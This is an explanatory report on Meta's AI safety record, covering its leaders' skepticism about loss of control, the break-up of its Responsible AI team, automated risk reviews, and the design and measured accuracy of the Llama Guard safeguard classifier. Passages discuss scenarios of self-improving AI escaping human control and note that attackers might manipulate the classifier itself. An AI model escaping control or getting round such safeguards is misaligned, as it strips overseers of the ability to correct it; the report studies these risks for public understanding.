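# Meta's AI safety practice: what a frontier lab led by AI risk skeptics does and leaves out

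## Who runs AI at Meta and what they believe about the risks

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is one of a handful of firms that build frontier AI models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what the technology can do. When Meta launched Muse Wonder in October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the stronger version second on its overall index, according to Business Today's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Wonder*. Its rivals OpenAI and Anthropic grew out of a worry that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Meta's AI work did not, and its best-known scientist, Yann LeCun, publicly called the worry "preposterous". He is an AI risk skeptic, someone who thinks it implausible that AI will escape human control and cause a catastrophe but who may take other harms seriously. The feared outcome is usually called loss of control,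 meaning that people permanently lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system.

Much of the argument about Meta concerns how it releases models. Training a model produces its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. In an open-weights release, which Meta's executives usually call open source, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and alter it, including its safeguards. In a closed release, people use the model through the company's products or servers and never hold the weights, so the company can still watch for misuse or withdraw the model. Before either kind of release, developers do red teaming, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully. Several large labs also publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

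### The labs inside the company

LeCun joined Facebook in December 2013 as founding director of its research lab, FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), according to Smith's *The rise of Yann LeCun* (2025). FAIR worked on long-term problems, most of them outside language models, but about a dozen researchers in its Paris office built the first Llama, the model family that made Meta a major AI developer. A separate product organisation, GenAI, then built Llama 2, 3 and 4, according to LeCun as paraphrased in Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Role in Llama AI Models* (2025).

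In May 2025 Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, divided the product side into two teams. According to his internal memo, reported in Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*, one team was responsible for the Meta AI assistant and the AI features in Meta's apps, and the other, called AGI Foundations, was responsible for Llama. FAIR stayed outside both. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling firm Scale AI and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Superintelligence means AI with abilities beyond those of any human. Wang also runs TBD Lab, the group that builds the frontier models and took over from GenAI.

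LeCun later told the Financial Times why GenAI fell from favour. He said its staff had used different versions of Llama 4 for different benchmarks, so the results "were fudged a little bit". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, then lost confidence in everyone involved, by LeCun's account. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports the interview. LeCun was leaving on bad terms when he gave it, but the reorganisation is documented.

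The main models, in order:

- Early 2023: Llama, from FAIR.
- July 2023: Llama 2, from GenAI, with open weights.
- July 2024: Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. Meta claimed that it was the first open model at the frontier, Transformer reported.
- April 2025: Llama 4, which fell short of the company's hopes.
- April 2026: Muse Spark, the first large language model from MSL, in a closed release.
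- July 2026: Muse Image, with a preview of Muse Video. Hindustan Times' *Meta unveils Muse media generation models, and signals shift to proprietary AI* expected the Muse family to replace the open Llama line.
- August 2026: Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model with open weights, small enough for a laptop. According to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, Meta also promised to open the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.
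- October 2026: Muse Wonder, closed, with subscriptions of up to $200 a month.
- November 2026: Muse Ember, a small, cheap model for repetitive work by AI agents, which Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* describes.

### What LeCun led

People who call Meta a lab led by skeptics usually have LeCun in mind, but "led" only partly describes his role. Fortune (2025) reported that he spent 12 years at the company, five as FAIR's founding director and seven as chief AI scientist. He therefore stopped running FAIR around 2018, about five years before the first Llama. As chief AI scientist he reported to Cox and, after June 2025, to Wang. In November 2025 he wrote that he had not worked on any Llama model, apart from a "very indirect" role in the first and a push for the open release of Llama 2, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI's Yann LeCun says he played only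 an indirect role*. Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta’s chief AI scientist Yann LeCun to leave Meta* (2025) reported that he announced the same month that he would leave at the end of the year to found a company.

None of these accounts describes LeCun as deciding on product safety or a release. He argued for opening Llama 2 and Meta did open it, which is evidence of influence, but Zuckerberg had the authority. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 Meta essay, Zuckerberg describes Meta as founder-controlled and writes that the chief executives of all frontier labs have extensive authority over model releases. LeCun's beliefs therefore matter mainly as the public case for Meta's approach, and Zuckerberg's as a guide to what the company would do.

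### LeCun's case against catastrophe

LeCun made his case in essays, interviews and posts over about a decade. Put as an explicit argument, it has three premises:

1. Intelligence does not imply a wish to dominate.
2. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Llama, are not a path to human-level AI.
3. Engineers will make more advanced AI safe step by step, as they did with aircraft.

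*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American essay by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, is the fullest statement about dominance. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, which leaves open what the goal is. They argue that humans want to survive and to rank above others because we are social primates and natural selection gave us those drives. Orangutans are also intelligent, but they live mostly alone and have little use for rank. AI systems never went through natural selection, so in their view these systems have no such drives unless somebody builds them in. LeCun and Zador's other worries about AI include weapons, lost jobs, growing inequality and failures in systems on which lives depend.

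Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, answered that nobody he knew of feared a malevolent machine. They feared instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, which help with almost any task and can harm people incidentally. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, will often push the rest to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those. This reply doesn't dispute LeCun's premise. A machine with no drive to dominate can still do great damage in pursuit of a badly specified goal, so the remaining dispute is whether people can specify goals well, which is an engineering question.

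LeCun told TIME in January 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through sight as a large language model is trained on. A large model trains on roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) at about two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, which comes to around 10¹⁵ bytes. He argued that most of what people know about the physical world comes from such experience and never appears in text, and that this is why language models hallucinate and cannot plan anything unlike what they saw in training. When he left Meta, he still called them a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence.

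Wang, LeCun's former superior, now disputes this. In November 2026 he wrote that the scientific problems of making AI more capable are probably solved, citing a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, that a mathematician had produced with Anthropic's Claude. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* reports that the proof had passed several computer checks and that independent mathematicians thought it almost certainly valid. The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that these systems can only repeat variations on their training, although Wang sells language models and mathematics is far from a toddler's grasp of the physical world. Even if LeCun is right about language models, the danger still arrives, only later and from a different design, which his new company exists to build.

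In a 2023 TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*, LeCun compared making AI safe to making aircraft safe. He said nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people aboard without testing it. Airliners became safe through decades of careful refinement, and he expected the same of AI. He also proposed hard-wiring a set of objectives into AI systems so that "by construction" they cannot produce an output that violates those objectives. He likened writing the objectives to writing laws for people. He lectured on this approach at Harvard in LeCun (2024), *Objective-Driven AI*, whose subtitle describes systems that can reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe".

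TIME's editors pointed out in a note beneath LeCun's answer that the trial and error that made flying safe killed thousands of passengers. Aviation could learn from those crashes, but a true loss of control over AI would leave nobody able to make the next correction. LeCun also conceded in the interview that engineers had not begun to solve the problem, because no good design for a superintelligent system existed yet. The models Meta was shipping were never built on the principle of safety by construction. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) explains that the company had earlier taught its models to handle risky scenarios one by one, for instance by refusing.

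LeCun told TIME in 2024 that if somebody did build a dangerous AI system, the answer would be "my good AI against your bad AI". Smarter, well-behaved systems would take down the bad ones, a job he compared to that of police or armies. He had suggested a version of this in 2016, in the post that Muehlhauser answered, proposing a narrow AI whose only job is to destroy the malevolent one. He marked that post as not really serious, but by 2024 he was serious about the idea. Zuckerberg made a similar idea company doctrine.

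### Zuckerberg's view

Zuckerberg's argument has always been more political than LeCun's. In July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, he claimed that open models would be safer than closed ones, even against unintended harms such as loss of control, because many outsiders can inspect them. He was more guarded in *Personal Superintelligence*, his letter of July 2025. He proposed giving everyone a superintelligent assistant that serves that person's own goals, but added that such systems would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

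Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay develops this into a theory that safety comes from a balance of power. He argues that if only one person has a superintelligent lawyer, that person wins regardless of the merits, but if everybody has one, courts become fairer than they are today. Likewise, in cybersecurity, he argues that widely available AI would let defenders repair the systems that attackers probe. On this view, the most dangerous course is for a lab to train a powerful model and keep it to itself. He rejects the idea of aligning one benevolent superintelligence with humanity because people's values conflict. He instead defines alignment as helping each person achieve their own goals within legal and safety limits.

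Whether power balances in this way depends on the field. Software defenders can patch a flaw with the same tool that found it, but a pathogen already in circulation cannot be patched. Zuckerberg is noticeably less sure about biological risk. He asks for humility and says Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear, which would work only if the first example is small. He also argues that people will not adopt agents they distrust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, alignment with individuals must have been achieved. But people's trust in agents that handle everyday errands is weak evidence of how a much more capable system would act.

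The essay also contains the best objection to its theory. Zuckerberg writes that an AI system that improves itself might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt, and so outweigh everyone else combined. His remedy is for Meta and other companies to keep the significant majority of computing power working on people's goals. That would require competitors to hold back in a race that he says puts companies that do so at a disadvantage. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path leads to "human replacement and disempowerment" and called for a government-backed pause.

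Zuckerberg is thus only partly an AI risk skeptic. He complains that talk about AI is "filled with doom", and he told the Financial Times in October 2026 that AI "can be engineered with normal guardrails" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race*). Yet he calls human control over AI the ultimate question of the balance of power. He shares LeCun's confidence in engineering, but not his belief that there is plenty of time for it. He expects superintelligence within a few years, from the kind of model that LeCun considers a dead end.

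Wang, who now heads Meta's AI work, has moved further, writing in a November 2026 essay that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over unconstrained self-improvement by AI, or over a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that he also defended Meta's safety processes as rigorous. He did not say whether Meta was on the "default path" he warned against. MSL's testers work under a framework that has covered loss of control since April 2026, which would make little sense if the division shared LeCun's opinion.

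### Four predictions

If beliefs like LeCun's and Zuckerberg's govern what a lab does, they should leave traces in its conduct. Commercial interest complicates the test, since a company that trails its rivals gains by giving models away and one that has caught up gains by selling them. With that allowance, four predictions follow for a lab of this kind:

1. It will work on present harms, such as dangerous answers and abuse by users, because skeptics accept that these are real and ordinary engineering can reduce them.
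2. It will omit loss of control from its tests and policies, because a lab has little reason to measure a danger that its leaders find implausible.
3. It will release weights freely, on the theory that wide access strengthens defenders more than attackers.
4. It will resist outside commitments, from regulation to the coordinated slowdown that Zuckerberg has rejected, because each lab can judge for itself how fast to move safely.

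## The record of safety teams inside Meta

The first two predictions concern what a lab of skeptics chooses to work on. The people it employs for safety work, and the powers it gives them, are fairly direct evidence of that. Responsible AI, the team whose break-up was reported in November 2023, fits both predictions. Its staff worked on present harms, namely bias and a lack of transparency in the algorithms behind Facebook and Instagram. They did not study loss of control, so dispersing them did not end any such research at Meta.

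### What the Responsible AI team did

Meta's Responsible AI team grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018, when the public learned that a political consultancy had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Mike Schroepfer, then chief technology officer, asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to examine how the company's algorithms affected society. Quiñonero Candela had built much of the system that targeted ads and ranked posts. He started in April 2018 with five people, and in 2020 the group merged with a privacy team and took its current name, according to *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021). Other press accounts date the team to 2019.

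The group's members first meant to write guidelines for product teams. They hoped it would later become the company's central hub for evaluating AI projects and stop those that broke the guidelines. For some months it had little money, and many of its ideas made no progress. In August 2018, Donald Trump accused the big platforms of suppressing conservatives. Three weeks later, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero Candela for the first time since the group's creation and made bias in AI the group's top priority, with more staff and funds.

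Hao argues that Facebook's leaders favoured work on bias because it helped to ward off regulation without slowing growth. She inferred this motive, partly from what anonymous former employees said. A Facebook spokesperson denied it, telling her that the company had built the team "because it was the right thing to do". There is stronger evidence that the team's mandate was narrow. Quiñonero Candela himself told Hao that changing the ranking of posts to hold back misinformation was a job for other teams, and she found no team that had been given that job.

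The group's main product was Fairness Flow, a tool that let engineers compare a model's accuracy for different groups of people. They could check, for instance, whether a face detector worked equally well across skin tones, or a speech recogniser across accents. Because definitions of fairness can conflict, the tool offered four of them, with guidance on when to use each.

*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) explained the reasoning behind the work by separating three levels at which a system can be unfair. A product may have unfair aims, a policy may translate acceptable aims into unfair rules, or an implementation may apply fair rules unevenly. Statistics can settle only questions about implementation. For aims and policies, people have to decide openly whose interests should give way, and engineers then measure whether the system makes the chosen trade-off.

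Bakalar and colleagues test a model using what they call the prevalence at the threshold. Suppose a model scores each post for the likelihood that it breaks a rule, and the platform removes every post above a cut-off. The engineers take the posts that score right at the cut-off and find what share from each group of users actually broke the rule. If the share is 60% for one group and 30% for another (figures invented for illustration), the platform is removing the second group's posts on weaker evidence. A model can pass this test and still remove more posts from one group if that group breaks the rule more often. For the human reviewers whose labels train the models, the team borrowed signal detection theory from psychology. It lets an analyst infer from a reviewer's past labels how much evidence that person requires before calling a post a violation, but only where the correct labels are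 known.

The team also published more than 20 "system cards", public explanations of how AI recommends content on Facebook and Instagram. Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, which was written partly with AI tools, gives this number in its summary of a 2023 Business Insider investigation. Some insiders thought the cards had taken too long. Both the tool and the cards deal with systems that rank, recommend or classify. The team had little reason to ask what a language model might help a stranger do, since Meta did not release Llama until 2023.

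### Eighteen months of reorganisation

In June 2022 Meta broke up its central AI organisation, which included Responsible AI, and moved Responsible AI to the Social Impact team. Meta (2022) explained that a central group had found it hard to integrate its work deeply into products, so the product groups would now own their AI systems. Jerome Pesenti, who ran the AI organisation, left the same month. Responsible AI's first head had already left in 2021, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*. Benzinga reports that Pesenti later said the team had turned towards legal compliance in 2022, a change he called "reasonable". One insider described the team's new purpose as making sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again".

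Three months later Meta closed a different group, Responsible Innovation. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, had set it up in 2018 to spot harms to society before a product shipped. Its two dozen or so engineers and ethics specialists consulted users, academics and outside privacy experts. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) relayed the news of the closure from The Wall Street Journal. Meta had just reported its first fall in revenue as a public company, and its shares had lost more than half their value that year. The company said it remained committed to the team's goals but preferred teams devoted to specific issues (GamesIndustry.biz, *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*). It did not guarantee every member a new job. According to Meta, most members were still at the company by March 2023 and working directly with product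 teams (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*).

Responsible AI, meanwhile, grew from 30 people in 2020 to nearly 40, then shrank to an estimated 25 by autumn 2023, according to Benzinga. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* confirms that some members lost their jobs earlier that year, and Business Insider called what was left "a shell of a team".

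The Information first reported the break-up of Meta's Responsible AI team in November 2023, citing an internal post, and Meta confirmed it on 18 November. Most members would move to the generative AI organisation, which built Llama 2, and some to AI infrastructure (Kaur, 2023, *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups*). A spokesperson said Meta wanted to bring the staff closer to the development of core products and technologies. Those who moved to generative AI would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts on responsible AI development and use". Meta described the change as a transfer and announced no layoffs with it. A few weeks later, it launched Purple Llama, a set of open safety tools.

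Meta's assurances from this period were poor predictors of what happened to its safety teams. Stewart published a blog post expressing optimism about Responsible Innovation a year before the company closed that team. In March 2023 Esteban Arcaute, the director of Responsible AI, told Bove that the work "continues to be a priority at Meta". His team ceased to exist less than eight months later.

The timing also weakens the case that skepticism about AI risk caused the break-up, since other companies broke up similar teams in those months. Twitter cut its ethical AI team in November 2022. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in January 2023 and said, much as Meta did, that it wanted the work done inside product and design teams, though it kept a central office for policy. Even OpenAI, whose founders cited catastrophic risk, dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a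 year after forming it to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves.

### Is a dispersed team a weaker one?

The practical case for dispersing safety staff is that a central team that writes guidelines often hears of a product late, when changes are harder to make, whereas an engineer inside the product group can alter the training data or design early on. Meta made this argument in 2022, saying that a central organisation can fail at "the last mile" between its research and a finished product. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* criticises the break-up but grants that staff placed this way could speak up about harms during development. The timing also supports the argument, because by late 2023 Meta's newest risks came from generative models, and most of the responsible AI team went to the people building them.

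The objection is that these people now answered to managers whose job was to launch products. Zvika Krieger, who directed Responsible Innovation until 2022, made the point about product staff in general in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). He said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not primarily judge them on privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. An embedded specialist who wants a delay is therefore asking colleagues to do worse on a measure that counts towards their own reviews.

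Schroepfer had made a better case for a central team while he was still chief technology officer. When Hao asked why he had created one instead of giving the task to existing groups, he said that an important, fast-moving and ill-defined area needs a dedicated team. Product teams take on more of the work as the area matures, he added, "but the central team is still needed" to keep up with the state of the art. Generative AI was very fast-moving and ill-defined in November 2023, so by the company's own earlier reasoning, it was a bad time to disperse its specialists.

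But the central team had not been very independent either. Zuckerberg set its priorities in one meeting, and its members struggled to win support for anything that might reduce growth. Being a separate team gave it a name and a budget, but the accounts are fairly consistent that it struggled to make others at the company change course.

### Who could stop a launch

Meta's Responsible AI team never obtained the power to "regulate" the safety of the company's AI, which IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* says it was formed to do. Hao found that fairness testing was still largely optional in early 2021. None of the teams working directly on the news feed, ads or other products had to do it, and nobody enforced the guidelines on which definition of fairness to use. Two years later, according to the IBTimes UK article, Business Insider reported that the team had little control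 over its own actions and that its initiatives went through lengthy negotiations before anything happened.

Facebook's policy department did have the power to halt a model, at least in practice, and if a former researcher's account is right, it used that power to stop a safety measure. In its documentation for Fairness Flow, the Responsible AI team had explained that a fair model will flag more conservative posts if conservatives post more misinformation than liberals, and more liberal posts if liberals post more. Staff under Joel Kaplan, the vice president for global policy, took fairness to mean that a model must not affect conservatives more than liberals, whatever each side posted. The researcher told Hao that Kaplan's staff once blocked a detector of medical misinformation on this ground, after it had noticeably cut the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. They would not let the researchers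 deploy it until it affected conservatives no more than liberals, which would have made it useless. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied that such cases formed a pattern and declined to discuss the retraining of misinformation models on the record. Many of the incidents came before Fairness Flow was in use.

Meta's risk reviewers had a more regular veto. They examined new features and changes to algorithms for effects on privacy, on minors and on the spread of harmful content. Privacy reviews had been compulsory since Meta's 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator. Allyn and Bond reported that product teams could not send an update to billions of users until the reviewers approved it. When Responsible AI broke up in November 2023, the reviewers kept their veto, but Meta lost a central source of tools and advice.

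Meta's plans in 2025 threatened the veto. In May, Allyn and Bond obtained internal documents showing that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team then checks for itself that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default, and the product team has to ask. Meta's headquarters in Ireland still makes decisions about products and data in the European Union.

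Meta disputed the reporting. It said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that human experts still handled "novel and complex issues". A company representative went further in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, and said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He also confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision.

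Both descriptions can be accurate. People may well remain in charge of the process, but they are now usually the people who want to launch, which removes the independent check whether an AI system or a clerk produces the list of requirements. The claim about low-risk decisions is harder to assess. If a company ships small updates constantly, nine in ten could plausibly carry little risk, and Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that automation could cut duplicated effort if people kept checking it. But according to the documents, Meta was also considering automated review for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, where a low-risk label is least convincing. A current employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible".

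These reviews covered features and algorithms in Meta's apps, not decisions about whether to publish a model's weights. An outsider also cannot infer much about effort or results from the existence of a veto. Reviewers who can block a launch may still approve everything, and Krieger recalled that some of Meta's self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. Equally, a few engineers from Responsible AI may have done more good inside the generative AI organisation than the whole team did outside it. Outsiders cannot tell from changes in reporting lines which of these happened.

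### Safety staff at Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta split the generative AI organisation that had taken in most of the Responsible AI team in May 2025, with no job losses, according to Axios. By 2026 its successor, Meta Superintelligence Labs, had safety teams that, unlike Meta's earlier groups, focused on the frontier models themselves.

Much of what is known about Meta's safety teams comes from job advertisements, which are reliable about how a company divides the work but much less so about how many people do it. One team, Preparedness, builds tests of frontier models and connects them with internal red teaming and the safeguards that follow. Its evaluations "directly inform risk assessments and launch decisions", according to Meta's *Research Engineer, Preparedness* (2026), and the company's leaders read and act on them. In the same month as that advertisement, Meta's *Program Manager,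 MSL Safety & Preparedness* (2026) advertised a job managing the company's safety frameworks and overseeing its risk assessment programmes. A Safety Alignment team trains models to follow the company's safety policies, according to Meta's *AI Research Scientist*.

At least one member of the division works on questions that would be pointless if LeCun were right. Felix Binder, a researcher on its alignment team, wants to shape a model's values early in training so that they hold through the extensive reinforcement learning (training by reward) that comes later. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes his work in its profile *Felix Binder*. The division also has a director of safety and alignment, according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety*. The second prediction, that such a lab will not work on loss of control, therefore fits Meta's staffing less well in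 2026 than it did in 2023.

The new structure combines features of the two Meta had tried before. The specialists again have their own teams, as Responsible AI did, and they work inside the division that builds the models, as Responsible AI's members did after it was broken up. They are also closer to release decisions than Responsible AI ever was, since launches are supposed to draw on their results. But the structure has the weakness Krieger described: Preparedness supplies the evidence, while formal sign-off belongs to the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, who also runs the division that builds the models.

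## Published tools: Purple Llama and Llama Guard

Published tools are better evidence of safety work than reporting lines, because outsiders can download the tools, run them and count their mistakes. On 7 December 2023, Meta launched Purple Llama, a project that publishes free safety tools for developers who build on language models. Its first tools were CyberSecEval, a set of cybersecurity tests, and Llama Guard, a safeguard classifier. This is a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe so that an application can block the unsafe ones.

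Purple Llama takes its name from computer security, where red teams attack a system, blue teams defend it and purple teams do both. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) argued that generative AI needs the same combination. CyberSecEval supplied attacks that show developers where a model fails, and Llama Guard supplied a defence to put around the model. Meta wanted to "level the playing field" for developers, many of whom have no red team, and it chose licences that permit commercial use. Meta's *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023) recommended, but did not require, that developers filter every prompt and answer by rules suited to their application.

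### How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe how Meta's generative AI group built the classifier. Among their executive sponsors they thank Esteban Arcaute, the former director of Responsible AI, so at least one senior member of the dispersed team had backed the project. They started from the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, mainly because it is cheap to run. They chose six categories of harm:

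- violence and hate
- sexual content
- guns and illegal weapons, including chemical and biological ones
- regulated or controlled substances
- suicide and self-harm
- criminal planning

All six categories concern harmful content or help with a harmful act. None covers a model that deceives its user, resists correction or pursues a goal of its own. This only weakly supports the prediction that a lab of skeptics will leave out loss of control. OpenAI's founders did worry about catastrophe, but the eleven categories in its moderation tool at the time also covered only hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. A content filter also examines one conversation at a time, which makes it poorly suited to detecting autonomous misbehaviour.

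For training data, Inan and colleagues took conversations that Anthropic had published for research on harmlessness. They kept only the first human message of each and had one of Meta's internal Llama models write new replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team then labelled every message and reply as safe or unsafe and assigned a category. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs, three quarters for training and the rest for testing. The categories are very uneven, with 3,915 prompts on criminal planning, 166 on weapons and 89 on self-harm, so the test set probably holds about 22 prompts on self-harm.

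When an application calls Llama Guard, it sends an instruction with four parts. The first lists the forbidden categories and describes what falls under each. The second specifies whether to judge the user's message or the chatbot's reply. The third is the conversation, and the fourth is the format in which Llama Guard must answer. Because the categories are in the instruction, a developer can rewrite them without retraining the model. To train the model for this, Inan and colleagues deleted categories from some of its training examples. If they deleted every category that a message violated, they also changed its label to "safe", which taught the model to apply only the categories listed in the instruction.

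In Meta's example, someone asks a chatbot how to buy a tiger in America. The application first sends the question to Llama Guard, which outputs "safe" because the question is harmless, and then passes it to the chatbot. The chatbot suggests stealing a tiger from a zoo. The application sends this reply to Llama Guard, which outputs "unsafe" and, on a second line, the code for criminal planning. The application then withholds the reply and can show a refusal instead.

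The verdict also comes with a degree of confidence. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. Llama Guard's first token is always meant to be "safe" or "unsafe", so an application can read off a score:

*s* = probability that the first token is "unsafe", given the instruction and the conversation

The application blocks the message if *s* is at least as high as a threshold *t* that the developer sets. If the zoo reply scored 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 would block it and a threshold of 0.8 would let it through. Suppose an application handles 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. With invented numbers, three thresholds might give these results:

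| Threshold | Harmful messages blocked | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked | Share of blocked messages that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 135 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 27 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 9 | 87% |

A classifier's recall is the share of harmful messages it catches, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. A lower threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, and the loss is much greater when harm is rare. At the middle threshold, the classifier blocks 3% of harmless messages. If only one message in a thousand is harmful, then out of a million messages it blocks 800 harmful ones and almost 30,000 harmless ones, or about 37 false alarms for each harmful message blocked. A developer whose users are nearly all innocent therefore has a commercial reason to set a high threshold and miss more harmful messages.

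### Results against other moderation tools

Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation tool and Perspective, which detects abusive comments. They scored each tool on a measure that combines precision and recall over all thresholds, where 1 is perfect.

| Tool | Meta's test, prompts | Meta's test, replies | OpenAI's test | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
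| OpenAI moderation | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

Meta's own test favors Llama Guard, which was trained on data from the same source with the same categories. OpenAI's tool, for instance, has no weapons category and scored 0.035 on weapons prompts. On OpenAI's test, Llama Guard came a close second, then took first place, with 0.872, once the instruction included a few examples for each category. ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, is the fairest of the tests because none of the three tools was trained on it. Llama Guard scored highest there too, but its score was about a third lower than on Meta's data.

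Inan and colleagues also compared Llama Guard, at a fixed threshold of 0.5, with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, instructed to act as a moderator. On Meta's test prompts, GPT-4 caught 95% of the harmful ones and Llama Guard 86%, but 28% of the prompts GPT-4 flagged were harmless, compared with 12% for Llama Guard. On replies, Llama Guard did better on both measures. This was a good result for a small model that anyone could run for free. Its developers were also candid about its limits. They had trained it on English examples, did not claim to have covered their whole policy, and warned that an attacker might manipulate the classifier itself.

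### From six categories to fourteen

By the third version of Llama Guard, Meta had replaced its own categories with a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Microsoft's model catalogue page *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes a classifier built on Llama 3.1 that works in eight languages. It also checks calls to search tools and to code interpreters, which run the code a model writes.

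The list now has 14 categories, according to *Llama Guard*, a documentation page from the software company Mozilla.ai. They are violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes, child exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, self-harm, sexual content, elections and code interpreter abuse. Code interpreter abuse comes closest to autonomous behaviour, but in Meta's own tests it means a user asking the model to attack the computer that runs its code. The number of categories more than doubled, but they still did not include loss of control. MLCommons wrote the list with many companies, so this was an industry-wide choice, not Meta's alone.

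Meta then extended the classifier to images. *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* reports results from Meta's own test of replies, measured by F1, which balances precision and recall. Scores ranged from 0.995 for indiscriminate weapons to 0.698 for child exploitation. The classifier had more misses and more false alarms on prompts than on replies, because the meaning of a prompt is often ambiguous.

Llama Guard 4 handles text and images in one model with 12 billion parameters. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* calls it the company's latest safeguard model and says that Meta designed it to work with Llama 4. NVIDIA's page for the model reproduces results from Meta's in-house tests. On answers in English, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of the harmful ones, wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones and had an F1 of 0.61. These figures imply that nearly half of the answers it blocked in the test were harmless.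 The 2023 paper's figures were much higher, but the two tests differ, so the gap doesn't prove that the classifier got worse. A developer who relies on Llama Guard 4 alone should expect it to miss roughly three in ten harmful answers.

### What outsiders measured

Independent scores are lower still. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compared classifiers on RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of prompts. Llama Guard 3 had an average F1 of 46.6 out of 100, and Llama Guard 4 averaged 41.7. The best competitors were PolyGuard-Qwen, with 80.9, and a version of Qwen3Guard, with 85.0. *OpenGuardrails* presents a rival product, so its developers had an interest in low scores for the others. But the gap is wide, and they had no obvious reason to inflate Qwen3Guard's score.

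Llama Guard 3 is about as weak in English as in other languages. It scored 50.0 in English and between 46 and 51 in each of the nine other languages listed separately, including Arabic, Chinese and Indonesian. WildGuard, another open classifier, scored 93.9 in English but 17.3 in Arabic. Llama Guard 4 is less consistent than Llama Guard 3, scoring 29.5 in Spanish, 37.6 in English and 50.2 in Japanese.

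A more likely explanation is that the test counts some content as harmful that isn't on the classifier's list of hazards, which lowers its score. Inan and colleagues had already described this problem in 2023. Rewriting the categories might recover some of the loss, as it did on OpenAI's test. But developers with no safety staff, for whom Purple Llama was meant to be most useful, are the least likely to rewrite them.

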